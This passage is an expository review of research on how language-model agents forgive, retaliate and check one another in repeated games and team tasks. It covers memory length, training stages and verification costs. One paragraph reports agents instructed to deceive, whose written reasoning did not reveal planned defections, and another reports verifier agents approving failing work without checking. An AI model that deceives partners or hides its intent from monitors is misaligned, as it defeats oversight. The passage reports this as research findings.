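Few of them used tit-for-tat or win-stay lose-shift. Tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, was among the most common cooperative strategies. Others waited for two defections and then retaliated twice, or waited for two or three and then gave up on cooperation. Under these rules, a single mistake causes no retaliation. But a partner that works out the rule can defect every other round, which would earn it an average of 4 points with the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Two failures caused by the same fault would also trigger retaliation, and trust can recover more slowly after failures that come close together.

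When the benefit of cooperating was largest, people cooperated 78 per cent of the time without errors, 82 per cent when one move in sixteen went wrong, and 59 per cent when one in eight did. The lower error rate did no visible harm, although the games averaged only about eight rounds, which left little time for prolonged retaliation. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists one replication attempt, which succeeded.

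People also looked further back in order to be lenient. Fudenberg and colleagues estimate that when there were errors, 65 per cent of players used strategies based on more than the last round, compared with 28 per cent when there were none. An agent that sees only the last round can't tell whether a partner's defection is its first in fifty rounds or its tenth in a row.

### How many defections to forgive

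With a longer record, an agent can estimate whether its partner means to cooperate. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) derives a limit from Bayes' rule. Suppose the partner either always means to cooperate or always means to defect, and the agent starts by giving the cooperative type a probability *q*. With an error rate ε, the agent should still think the partner cooperative after *k* defections in *h* rounds if

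*k* < ½ [ *h* + ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)) / ln((1 − ε)/ε) ].

An agent that starts 95 per cent sure its partner intends to cooperate should forgive a first-round defection if one move in eight goes wrong, but not if only one in a hundred does. After ten rounds, it should forgive up to five defections at either error rate.

At the lower error rate, a partner that always means to cooperate would accidentally defect five times in only about one in 40 million sets of ten rounds. An agent using the formula forgives five defections only because the formula's one alternative, a partner that always means to defect, would be equally unlikely to cooperate five times. The formula leaves out partners that deliberately defect half the time. This omission makes the agent too forgiving, whereas leaving out conflicting orders made an agent too suspicious in the worked example with the overwritten files.

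### Language-model agents in a feud

Language-model agents can fall into alternating retaliation, much as two tit-for-tat players do. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, had copies of Gemma-3-12B, a small open model from Google, play 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with one action in ten reversed. In one game without messages between the agents, an agent defected on purpose in round 6 to "probe the opponent's strategy". The agents then answered each other's defections, and one often returned to cooperation just as the other retaliated. By round 20, each had concluded that the other was unlikely to cooperate again, and both defected until the end.

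In games between agents with neutral instructions, an agent returned to cooperation after mutual defection with probability 0.09. If the two agents decided independently, both would return in the same round less than 1 per cent of the time, and an agent that returned alone would usually be worse off. When the agents could send messages, the probability that an agent returned to cooperation rose to 0.22.

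Retaliation doesn't always last. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), a study of an economic game, the experimenters made an agent's opponent defect in round 6, and the agent retaliated. In the next round they made the opponent concede more than cooperation required, and the agent immediately returned to its cooperative choice. This was a single demonstration with an unusually clear concession, so it shows only that recovery is possible.

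### The Memory Curse

*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a longer record of past rounds often made cooperation between language-model agents worse, even though a long record can help people overlook an isolated mistake. The researchers tested seven models by having copies of the same model play each other for up to 500 rounds. The agents were told to maximise their long-run payoff and knew there was a 99 per cent chance of another round after each one. The researchers varied how many past rounds the agents could see, from none to 80, and ran each combination three times.

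One of the four games was the prisoner's dilemma. In the public goods game, a simpler version of Madmoun and Lahlou's shared-pot game, three players each kept or contributed a single point. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each claimed between 2 and 5 points and both received the lower claim, with a bonus of 2 for the lower claimant and a penalty of 2 for the higher. Cooperating meant claiming 5. The fourth was called a trust game, but its two players chose simultaneously whether to cooperate, unlike those in Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe's experiment.

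Agents mostly defected when they could see no history, and usually cooperated much more when they could see one or two rounds. As the visible history grew from two rounds to 80, cooperation declined in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game and stayed at 90 per cent or more in the other ten. Average cooperation across all 28 fell from 77 per cent to 50 per cent. The table gives some examples.

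| Model | Game | 2 rounds visible | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Prisoner's dilemma | 92.1% | 23.4% | 20.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Prisoner's dilemma | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Trust game | 92.7% | 57.6% | 7.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Public goods | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Trust game | 50.8% | 32.8% | 6.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Trust game | 98.0% | 90.2% | 98.3% |
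| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Traveller's dilemma | 88.9% | 34.7% | 8.0% |

The same model could cooperate steadily in one game and stop cooperating in another, so forgiveness isn't a fixed trait of a model. Cooperation was easiest in the prisoner's dilemma, where five of the seven models cooperated almost without exception at every memory length from one round up. This is weak evidence that they forgive, because the researchers did not add any errors. If two copies cooperate from the start and never slip, they have no defections to forgive, however much they remember.

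Where cooperation slipped, the result could depend heavily on the early rounds. With 40 rounds visible, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 34 per cent cooperation in the traveller's dilemma, with a standard deviation of 47 points across the three runs, so some runs must have been almost wholly cooperative and others almost wholly uncooperative. Liu and colleagues suggest that an occasional defection sets off a retaliation, and both stay in the visible record for many rounds, encouraging further defection.

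In groups with mixed memory lengths, the agents with longer memories did the retaliating. In the trust game, the researchers paired an agent that remembered two rounds with one that remembered 80. In all five models tested, the long-memory agent cooperated less, by 10 to 28 percentage points. With Llama-4-Scout, the short-memory agent cooperated 32 per cent of the time and the long-memory agent 4 per cent.

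In larger groups, the effect of long memories depended on the model. In the public goods game, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation fell from 47 per cent when all three agents had short memories to 28 per cent when one had a long memory and 16 per cent when two did. Llama-4-Scout's rose from 83 to 89 and then 90 per cent across the same groups, and fell to 46 per cent only when all three agents had long memories. Forgiveness could also put an agent at a disadvantage. When one short-memory GPT-OSS-20B agent played with two long-memory ones, it contributed 38 per cent of the time and they contributed 5 per cent, so its contributions mostly benefited the others.

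### The record or its length

A prompt's length alone can confuse a language model. Liu and colleagues tested for this by keeping 80 rounds of the trust game visible but replacing all but the most recent with invented rounds in which both players cooperated.

| Model | 2 real rounds, nothing else | 78 invented rounds, then 2 real | 40 invented, then 40 real | 80 real rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
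| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.8% | 97.4% | 31.6% | 6.9% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 45.0% | 87.9% | 11.6% | 2.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 51.2% | 84.0% | 10.6% | 9.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 37.8% | 45.4% | 28.5% | 34.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.7% | 36.3% | 13.5% | 3.4% |

Length alone didn't cause the collapse, since cooperation recovered while the length stayed the same. Hiding a bad past isn't the whole explanation either, because the first two columns show that every model cooperated more with 78 good rounds in its record than with no older record at all. A long memory can therefore support cooperation or prolong a quarrel, depending on whether the past was good or bad.

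In a further test with the traveller's dilemma, the invented rounds included mutual defections as well as mutual cooperation. With two real rounds at the end, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 42 per cent of the time after an all-cooperative history and 3 per cent after a mixed one. Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100 per cent of the time after both histories.

Responding to a partner's record is sensible, so these results don't justify cleaning agents' memories. An agent relying on the invented history would expose itself to another betrayal if its partner really had defected 78 times. The harm in these games arose because each agent treated the other's past retaliation as proof that cooperation was no longer possible, when both could have done better.

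### Does reasoning make it worse?

The agents normally wrote out their reasoning before choosing. Liu and colleagues repeated the games with an instruction to give only the choice. With 80 rounds visible, this change raised Llama-3.3-70B's cooperation in the trust game from 6.9 to 100 per cent, and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's in the traveller's dilemma from 8 to 85 per cent. Across all 28 combinations at that length, cooperation was higher without written reasoning in 17, lower in four, and 100 per cent either way in seven.

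Those two gains were the largest, and many of the others were small. Some of the agents may also have been ignoring their partners rather than forgiving them. Without written reasoning, Gemma-3-12B never contributed in the public goods game at eight of the nine history lengths, and in the prisoner's dilemma it cooperated almost every time, even when it could see no history. An agent that ignores its partner's moves can't be drawn into lasting retaliation, but it also can't protect itself from a partner that keeps defecting.

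### Suspicion, or no thought of the future

Liu and colleagues tested whether the decline occurs because agents with long memories become steadily more suspicious. They counted words in the agents' written reasoning from two lists, one with words such as "betray", "risk" and "exploit", and the other with words such as "trust", "mutual" and "long-term". The table shows how often words from each list appeared per thousand words when two rounds were visible and when 80 were.

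| Model | Cooperative words, 2 to 80 rounds | Suspicious words, 2 to 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 35.6 to 15.3 | 14.4 to 12.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 16.8 to 10.7 | 9.9 to 9.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 23.8 to 19.1 | 17.5 to 16.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42.0 to 37.9 | 11.2 to 10.7 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 30.4 to 28.3 | 11.5 to 12.3 |

Suspicious language stayed about level and even fell slightly in four of the five models. Cooperative language fell in all five, by more than half in GPT-OSS-20B. In a separate count of forward-looking words and words about risk and past patterns, forward-looking words made up 50 per cent of the total at 80 rounds in the combinations where cooperation held, and 34 per cent where it declined. The agents seem to have stopped considering what they could gain by cooperating again, without becoming more afraid of each other.

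Even so, the agents may have distrusted each other. In round 256 of one trust game, Gemma-3-12B noted that its partner always defected and wrote, "No change in strategy is warranted given the opponent's unwavering behavior." The wording doesn't sound suspicious, but the agent plainly expected another defection. It had stopped asking why its partner defected, or whether its own defections were the reason. If its partner reasoned the same way, both predictions were correct, and neither agent could discover that the other would have welcomed mutual cooperation.

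Word counts are also a crude measure. "Mutual defection" adds a word to each list, and "I cannot trust them" counts as cooperative language. Written reasoning may also leave out what drives the choice. Tirapongprasert and colleagues told some of their Gemma-3-12B agents to deceive, then examined rounds in which these agents had promised to cooperate but defected. The wording of the agents' reasoning did not distinguish planned defections from accidents caused by noise. The model's internal activity separated the two perfectly, but there were only 25 accidents to test.

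To test whether looking ahead protects cooperation, Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on 1,751 examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game, selected for their style of reasoning and not for the final choice. With 80 rounds visible, cooperation rose from 50 to 99.9 per cent in that game, from 85 to 100 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma, from 35 to 100 per cent in the trust game and from 17 to 96 per cent in the traveller's dilemma. The training data included no examples from the last three games.

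The training may have taught the model only to cooperate, because 98 per cent of the forward-looking pieces ended in a cooperative choice. The effect carried over to games with different labels for the cooperative action, so the model had learned more than a label. But the trained model played only copies of itself. Playing it against a partner that always defects would help show whether it had learned to value the future, because it should then stop cooperating, whereas a model that had learned only to cooperate would continue.

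### Training and newer models

All seven models in *The Memory Curse* had weights that anyone could download, and most were small. *Coopshift*, a follow-up by several of the same researchers (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026), investigated where the problem comes from. It compared three stages in the training of seven other open model families, none with more than about 8 billion parameters. The first stage is the base model, which has only learned to predict text. Developers then train it on example answers, and later adjust it using preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played 200 rounds of seven games, seeing either the last two rounds or the last 40.

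Across the six games with a simple choice between cooperating and not, the longer record reduced cooperation by about 1 percentage point in the base models, 8 points after training on examples, and 11 points after the final stage. At both later stages, cooperation fell in all seven model families. The difference between the 8-point and 11-point drops could be due to chance.

The base models' cooperation may have held steady because they chose almost at random, rather than because they forgave defections. In a game where each player could pay to benefit the other two, and with 40 rounds visible, they cooperated 53 to 54 per cent of the time, close to the rate expected by chance. The rate was the same whether the total benefit was 2.4 times the cost or barely above it. Training that helps a model understand the game and read the record may also enable it to keep retaliating for past defections.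 In one model family, a later stage of training raised cooperation overall, but a longer record still reduced cooperation more than it did in the base model.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the agents retaliate in order to protect future cooperation. They gave models a single public goods decision, told them it was the last round, so retaliation couldn't influence later play, and either showed or hid the record of earlier rounds. Showing the record still lowered contributions by 16 percentage points after training on examples and by 12 points after the final training stage, though the models varied widely. Some of them seem to respond to past defections even when there is no future cooperation to protect.

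There is little evidence on newer models. Baltaji and Varshney (2026), in *When Transparency Backfires*, tested GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 in a public goods game with a leader who could fine members and take bribes. They found that showing past contributions, bribes and fines had mixed effects on how much members gave. It is also unsafe to extrapolate from older models. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared 25 models and found that cooperation rates changed sharply between generations, in opposite directions for different developers. Neither capability gains nor announced training changes predicted these shifts. A team that replaces one member's model with a newer version may therefore need to retest how that member responds to a mistake.

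## What suspicion costs a team in checking and delay

An agent that doubts its partner can keep cooperating but check the partner's work before relying on it, instead of retaliating or leaving. This is often sensible, but each check takes time and resources even when the work is sound. A team that checks everything may never finish.

### When a check pays

Suppose the heavy robot can send a drone to inspect the floor before it drives in. The inspection costs *c*, waiting for it costs *d*, and it always gives the right answer. As before, *p* is the probability that the scanning robot's report is right, and *L* is the loss from relying on a wrong one. Relying without an inspection means an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*L* from wrong reports. The inspection removes that loss, so it pays when

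*c* + *d* < (1 − *p*)*L*.

If *L* is 20 and the inspection carries a loss of 1, inspecting is worthwhile whenever trust is below 0.95. If the delay adds a loss of 2, inspecting is worthwhile only when trust is below 0.85. A robot that is 90 per cent sure of its partner should therefore inspect the floor when there is plenty of time, but not when the delay adds that loss.

The robot can also leave. If a successful rescue is worth 10, inspecting first is worth 10*p* − 3 on average, so below 30 per cent trust the robot should leave without inspecting. At 50 per cent trust it should inspect. Without the drone it would have to refuse at that level of trust, because its reliance threshold would be 20/30, or about 67 per cent. Checking can therefore let agents cooperate when they don't trust each other enough to do so without it.

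Real checks also miss problems. In *TeamBench* (2026), which gives language-model agents separate roles, the verifier agents approved 49.4 per cent of failing work when they reached a verdict. Some approved it without looking at the evidence, and others repeated the worker's claim that the job was done. If the drone caught only about half of unsound floors, the inspection with a total cost of 3 would be worthwhile only when trust was below about 0.70.

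*Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives a rule for when a more thorough check catches enough extra errors to justify the extra resources it uses. At 80 per cent trust and with *L* at 20, raising the share of errors caught from half to nine tenths is worth 0.4 × 0.2 × 20, or 1.6. If the checking agent's own mistakes would spoil half of its jobs anyway, the improvement is worth only 0.8.

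### Checks that cannot change the decision

A check has value only if some result would make the agent act differently. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent whose record of a customer's address is sixty days old. The agent should send printed documents there without asking, but confirm the address before sending something valuable. The paper shows that as the stakes rise, the best choice can move from relying on the memory to checking it, and then to skipping the check and refusing to act.

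Suppose, for example, that the heavy robot is 90 per cent sure of the report, success is worth 10, and the drone is right nine times in ten. If the drone approves the floor, the odds that it is sound are 81 to 1. If the drone rejects it, the odds are even. When the loss from a fall is less than 10, the robot should go in even after a rejection, and when it is more than 810, the robot should stay out even after an approval. In both cases the inspection can't change the robot's decision, so it is useless even if it takes no time or effort.

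Language models often buy useless checks. In 74 of Chu and Huang's scenarios, a model could pay to test one of two partners before deciding whether to replace one. Testing was worthwhile in 42 scenarios and a waste in the other 32. Claude Sonnet 5 bought a test in 29 of those 32, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. In 17 of the 32, neither test could have reduced later costs even if it had been free, but Sonnet still bought one in 15. Models skipped worthwhile tests less often. Claude Haiku 4.5 skipped the most, eight of 42.

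### The escape game

Yujiao Chen's *Trust Between AI Agents* compares six language models, measuring how much their agents check one another and how well the teams do as a result. Chen's earlier preprint, *Trust under fire* (May 2026), examined excessive checking after failures, using one model at a time.

Four agents have to escape from a room with a four-part password. Each agent knows one arithmetic puzzle, whose answer is one part of the password. For the other three puzzles, it can see which agents have endorsed an answer but not the answer itself. In each round an agent can pass, pay one coin to see another agent's puzzle and solve it independently, or volunteer a password. If the password is right, all the surviving agents escape. If it is wrong, the volunteer dies. If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates one agent at random. Each agent starts with four coins and scores whatever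 it has left if it escapes, or nothing if it dies.

The same model controls three of the agents, and the fourth follows a script that determines when its answer is wrong. The others aren't told when this happens, but they can discover a wrong answer by checking the puzzle and getting a different result, or suspect one when a volunteer dies. The scripted agent always has the fourth puzzle, so anyone who checks that puzzle is checking that agent's work.

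Some models check a lot no matter who their partner is, so Chen compared each model with a version of itself that reasoned normally during a game but remembered nothing from earlier games. When a partner had been reliable and the model with memory checked less than the version without it, Chen counted the difference as trust.

In one condition the scripted agent was always right. In the others it failed in set games of an 11-game run: game 1, games 1 and 2, games 1 to 3, games 4 and 5, or games 1 and 5. Chen ran each failure schedule ten times per model and the reliable condition five times, and used at least 50 separate games for each memoryless baseline.

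### How trust formed and broke

The table gives the average number of checks per game, leaving out games in which the scripted agent was wrong.

| Model | No memory | Partner always right | Partner failed in game 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 |
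| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 |

With a reliable partner, the first four models cut their checking by roughly 60 to 85 per cent. GPT-5.4-mini cut its checking by about 40 per cent from an already low level. Gemini 2.5 Flash made almost six checks a game even when its partner had never been wrong, and its small reduction could be due to chance.

A failure in the first game comes before the agents have any reason to trust their partner, so it can only slow the growth of trust. GPT-5.1 and Opus still checked less than their memoryless versions, but more than they did with a reliable partner. Gemini 3.1 Pro checked as much as its memoryless version. Sonnet checked as much on average as it did with a reliable partner, but the average leaves out the first game, when agents have not yet learned to check less, and this may hide a small increase.

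Failures in games 4 and 5 are a better test of broken trust, because the partner has already been right three times. With this schedule of failures, Opus averaged 2.51 checks a game, compared with 1.33 when the partner never failed, and Sonnet averaged 2.87, compared with 2.20.

### Suspicion of one partner or of the whole team

After a failure, an agent can check the partner that failed or become more suspicious of everyone. To distinguish the two, Chen measured the share of checks aimed at the scripted agent. After a failure in game 1, GPT-5.1 aimed 48 per cent of its checks at that agent, compared with 7 per cent for its memoryless version. Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed 28 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for its memoryless version. For Opus and Sonnet, the share stayed at about a quarter. Chen concludes that GPT-5.1 and Gemini Pro target the partner that failed, while Opus and Sonnet recheck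 the whole team.

Comparing the same models with and without a failure gives a different result. These approximate numbers are each model's checks per game multiplied by the share of those checks aimed at the scripted agent.

| Model | Checks on the scripted agent: no failure | After failure in game 1 | Checks on the others: no failure | After failure in game 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.62 |
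| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.16 | 0.52 | 1.17 | 1.59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 1.67 | 1.65 |

Only GPT-5.1 aimed most of its extra checks at the culprit. Gemini Pro added about 1.4 checks a game on teammates that had done nothing wrong, more than three times as many as Opus. Sonnet hardly changed. These numbers are rough because there were so few runs, but they make it hard to divide the models into those that blame the culprit and those that blame everyone.

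Whether to suspect the whole team depends on what caused the failure. If all four agents use the same faulty calculator, one wrong answer is a good reason to check everyone. If one agent's carelessness caused the failure, checking the others wastes time and coins.

*Bad Apples in the Kitchen* (Heo, Kim and Suh, 2026) measured how general suspicion affects the output of teams with no culprit. Four GPT-5.4-mini agents had three minutes to make as many soups as they could in a simulated kitchen, and could chat while they worked. Some teams were told to point out bottlenecks and ask the relevant teammate about them. Others were also told to identify who was causing the breakdown. When everyone was cooperating, the stronger instruction cut the number of soups by 37.5 per cent.

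Other teams had a troublemaker with hidden instructions. It promised one thing and did another, took over its teammates' jobs, or left ingredients on out-of-the-way tables. The agents found the misplaced ingredients hardest to diagnose, and the stronger instruction helped only in that case.

Blaming the right agent did not reliably restore the team's output. The others eventually directed a correction at the troublemaker in at least 88 per cent of episodes of each type. But they sent a message that also described the problem in 61 per cent of episodes with broken promises and only 31 per cent of those with misplaced ingredients. Output recovered after detection when promises were broken, but not reliably when ingredients were misplaced. Nothing the team said could change the troublemaker's behaviour, so the others had to work around it. In almost half of the corrections to broken promises,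 the speaker changed its own plans instead of giving the troublemaker an order.

Heo and colleagues recommend targeted suspicion, but they tested only weaker and stronger general instructions. The stronger one also told agents to find someone to blame, which could by itself disrupt a team where nobody is at fault. Telling agents to look for a culprit only after a particular kind of failure would be a fairer test of targeting.

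### Failures close together and far apart

Chen also found that two failures close together could leave more suspicion than two further apart. The table gives the full results for the two Claude models. "Share" is the percentage of checks aimed at the scripted agent.

| Games with failures | Opus: checks per game | Opus: share | Sonnet: checks per game | Sonnet: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.33 | 12% | 2.20 | 24% |
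| 1 | 2.11 | 25% | 2.19 | 25% |
| 1 and 2 | 2.23 | 53% | 2.13 | 57% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 2.59 | 59% | 2.15 | 45% |
| 4 and 5 | 2.51 | 27% | 2.87 | 39% |
| 1 and 5 | 2.27 | 37% | 2.11 | 24% |

After failures in games 1 and 2, both models aimed more than half of their checks at the culprit. After failures in games 1 and 5, Opus aimed 37 per cent of its checks at the culprit and Sonnet 24 per cent, even though the last failure was more recent. The total amount of checking was almost the same on both schedules, so the timing of the failures mainly affected whom the agents checked.

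Chen suggests that the agents remember their partner through a short summary, and that two failures in a row lead them to summarize the partner as unreliable. The results for games 4 and 5 don't fit this well. Those failures were also consecutive, but Opus aimed a smaller share of its checks at the culprit than it did when the failures were four games apart.

Another possible explanation is that agents notice early failures more easily. In the first two games they are still checking a lot, so they can find out whose answer was wrong. By the fifth game they may have stopped checking the scripted agent, and they can learn from a volunteer's death only that some part of the password was wrong. Announcing each failure to the agents would help separate these explanations.

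A good record before the failures affected the models differently. In the last three games, Opus aimed 39 per cent of its checks at the culprit if the failures had come in games 4 and 5, and 55 per cent if they had come in games 1 and 2. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro instead aimed a larger share at the culprit after the later failures. GPT-5.1's share was 92 per cent after late failures and 82 per cent after early ones, while Gemini's was 43 per cent and 21 per cent. Opus seems to have given its partner some credit for the three good games, while the other two models stayed more suspicious of a partner that had failed after a good start.

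### What too much checking cost

The next table shows the average number of coins each agent scored per game.

| Games with failures | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.80 | 3.39 | 3.08 | 3.79 | 3.44 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 3.26 | 2.98 | 2.86 | 2.53 | 2.54 | 1.17 |
| 1 and 2 | 2.87 | 2.68 | 2.71 | 1.92 | 2.38 | 0.69 |
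| 1, 2 and 3 | 2.60 | 2.35 | 2.55 | 2.01 | 2.09 | 0.93 |
| 4 and 5 | 2.83 | 2.47 | 2.40 | 2.57 | 2.35 | 0.75 |
| 1 and 5 | 2.92 | 2.70 | 2.70 | 1.86 | 2.11 | 1.03 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash, which never formed trust, came last in every condition. Across the conditions with failures, 44 per cent of its agents survived, compared with 84 per cent for GPT-5.1. Random elimination after a round in which nobody volunteered caused 99 per cent of deaths among Gemini's agents and between 68 and 83 per cent among each of the other models' agents.

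Flash's agents lost more by dying than by spending coins. The three agents together made 5.6 checks a game, which left each with about 2.1 of its four coins. With the same number of checks but GPT-5.1's survival rate, they would have scored about 1.8 coins a game instead of about 0.9. GPT-5.1's agents scored about 2.9.

GPT-5.1 came first in every condition, but the order of the models below it changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost matched GPT-5.1 when its partner was reliable, because it made few checks. After a failure in game 1, it made more than four times as many checks and its score fell by a third. Sonnet came only fifth with a reliable partner, because it kept checking anyway. But failures changed its behaviour less, so its score fell less, and it came second when the partner failed in the first two or three games. Gemini 3.1 Pro was back in second place when the failures came in games 4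 and 5, perhaps because it had already done well in the first three games.

These scores depend heavily on the rules. Suppose an agent has four coins, doubts only the scripted agent's answer, and knows that nobody else is about to volunteer. Volunteering now is worth 4*p* coins on average. If the agent checks first, it pays a coin and has a one in four chance of elimination before it can volunteer, so it can expect 0.75 × 3, or 2.25 coins. Checking is better only if *p* is below about 56 per cent. Without the random elimination, checking would be better whenever *p* was below 75 per cent.

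### When heavy checking would win

Flash's checks did prevent mistakes. Chen's figures for survival and causes of death imply that about 2 per cent of the passwords Flash agents volunteered were wrong, compared with about 9 per cent for GPT-5.1.

This could have put Flash ahead in a game with different payoffs. Suppose waiting is harmless, a check costs a tenth of a coin, and the team has one attempt at the password. If it is wrong, every agent loses 20 coins. If each model kept its own checking habits and error rates, GPT-5.1's agents would average about 1.8 coins a game and Flash's about 3.3. Deciding whether to send a large, irreversible payment is closer to this game than to Chen's. Chen's game is more like a rescue or a spreading computer failure, where doing nothing causes further harm.

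Other features of the experiment limit what it can show about checking. The puzzles involved only one- and two-digit arithmetic, so a capable model could be almost certain of its own check, but in harder work the checker may also be wrong. The scripted partner could not explain a mistake, apologise, or respond to repeated checking by becoming less helpful. The six models tested are now old, and six is too few to establish that more capable models are better at forming trust, even though the four that formed it strongly were the more capable ones.

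### Choosing what to check

Checking less can sometimes produce better work than checking everything. *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 500 software repair tasks. A small model scored each action a coding agent proposed. If the score was low, the agent generated alternatives and the small model chose among them. With MiniMax-M2.7 as the coding model, this happened at 3.4 per cent of steps.

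| Checking | Tasks solved | Cost compared with no checking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.5% | 1.00 |
| Every step, by the coding model | 75.3% | 3.35 |
| Every step, by a small model | 76.4% | 2.26 |
| Selected steps, by a trained small model | 77.2% | 1.09 |

The methods in the table differ by at most 1.9 percentage points in tasks solved, and results for a single method varied between runs by roughly 0.7 to 1.9 points, so the saving in cost is the clearer result. The cost figures leave out the expense of running the small model. In an earlier trial, checking only the steps near the end of a task worked better than checking at regular intervals. The agents were checking their own next actions, but a team must also choose which parts of a partner's work to inspect.

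A team that checks results only when its members disagree can end up with more wrong answers than one that checks at random. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni, 2026) shows this in a mathematical model where nine agents vote on a yes-or-no question. Each agent is normally wrong 20 per cent of the time, but in one case in ten they all rely on the same bad evidence. If the bad evidence makes each agent wrong 80 per cent of the time, checking close votes leaves 7.9 per cent of final answers wrong, compared with 9.1 per cent for the same number of random checks. If it makes each agent wrong 90 per cent of the time, checking close votes leaves 10.0 per cent wrong, compared with 9.4 per cent for random checks.

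When the agents' errors are more strongly correlated, they agree on the wrong answer, so the vote is no longer close and nobody checks it. Checking the cases where a check would most reduce the expected error brings the figure down to 6.7 per cent, but to do this the team must estimate how often its members make the same mistake.

### What the amount of checking measures

*Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) also defines trust as reduced checking. This separates trust from cooperation, because an agent can cooperate while watching its partner closely. In the paper's model of repeated games, a trusting player starts with tit-for-tat and gives up some of its payoff to check its partner's move every round. Once it has seen enough cooperation, it checks only occasionally. If it then catches a defection, it returns to tit-for-tat permanently.

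Checking a trusted partner only occasionally saves money and can prevent retaliation over an accident, because the player never sees a mistaken defection in an unchecked round. The risk is a partner that cooperates until it has earned trust and then always defects. If the player checks one round in ten, such a partner can defect for ten rounds on average before the player catches it. In the model, trust helped cooperation most when the temptation to defect was strong and least in the stag hunt, though it helped there too when players sometimes made mistakes. *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (2020), an earlier study of the idea, predicts that people will be especially likely to use this shortcut with intelligent machines, because machines' actions are probably more expensive to verify.

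An agent can check less without having come to trust a particular partner. In the escape game, Opus wrote that "Games 3-10 have established a perfectly reliable coordination pattern". It may have learned both that the scripted agent is reliable and that volunteering quickly works in this game. It also checked the other teammates less. The extra checking after failures shows that the partner's record mattered, but not how much of the original fall came from trust in that partner.

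The amount of checking also doesn't show whether an agent trusts its partners sensibly. Chu and Huang found that Claude Sonnet 5 was willing to pay for information about a partner but overlooked chances to learn by working with it. In one scenario, the model could follow one adviser's route or reserve the routes of two advisers. Sonnet reserved both, which was slightly cheaper at first but showed only whether at least one route had worked. Following one adviser would have revealed whether that adviser was reliable and reduced the expected total cost from 9.28 to 8.68. Across seven pairs of similar scenarios, Sonnet bought a worthwhile audit every time one was available, but never chose to learn the same thing through ordinary work.

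Asking agents about trust is even less informative. Buyl and colleagues tried 24 ways of building a model's trust in its partner. Those that most increased the trust it reported on a questionnaire tended to increase its investments, which were capped at $1,000, the least (correlation −0.54). The study also measured how easily the partner could persuade the model on two sets of questions. Changes on the two sets correlated strongly with each other (0.88), but their correlations with changes in the questionnaire scores were only between −0.34 and 0.13.

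A few friendly messages were also enough to make GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 say they trusted their partner much more, although the partner had done nothing to earn it. The same kind of small talk made models 16 to 18 percentage points more likely, on average, to change their answer to a contentious question, even though the arguments against that answer stayed the same. Buyl and colleagues didn't let the models pay to check what their partner told them, so their experiment can't show whether agents that are easier to persuade also check less.

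## How distrust changes what a group of agents believes

A team often has to act on things most of its members haven't seen. Suppose four robots are searching a building and one reports that the north stairs have collapsed. The others risk wasting time on a longer route if they believe a false report, or sending a robot onto broken stairs if they ignore a true one. Making the robots more suspicious protects them from a liar, but it also makes them more likely to ignore a truthful member who knows something the others don't.

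### Suspicion and discrimination

Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty, separates how suspicious a listener is from how well it can tell true reports from false ones. Suppose a robot scores each report by how convincing it seems. False reports average 0 and true reports average 1, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The robot believes any report that scores above a cut-off. With the cut-off at 0, it believes 84 per cent of true reports and 50 per cent of false ones. Raising the cut-off to 1 reduces the false reports it believes to 16 per cent, but also reduces the true ones to 50 per cent. To reduce both errors, the robot has to get better at telling reports apart. If true reports averaged 2, a robot with a cut-off of 1 would believe 84 per cent of them and still only 16 per cent of false ones.

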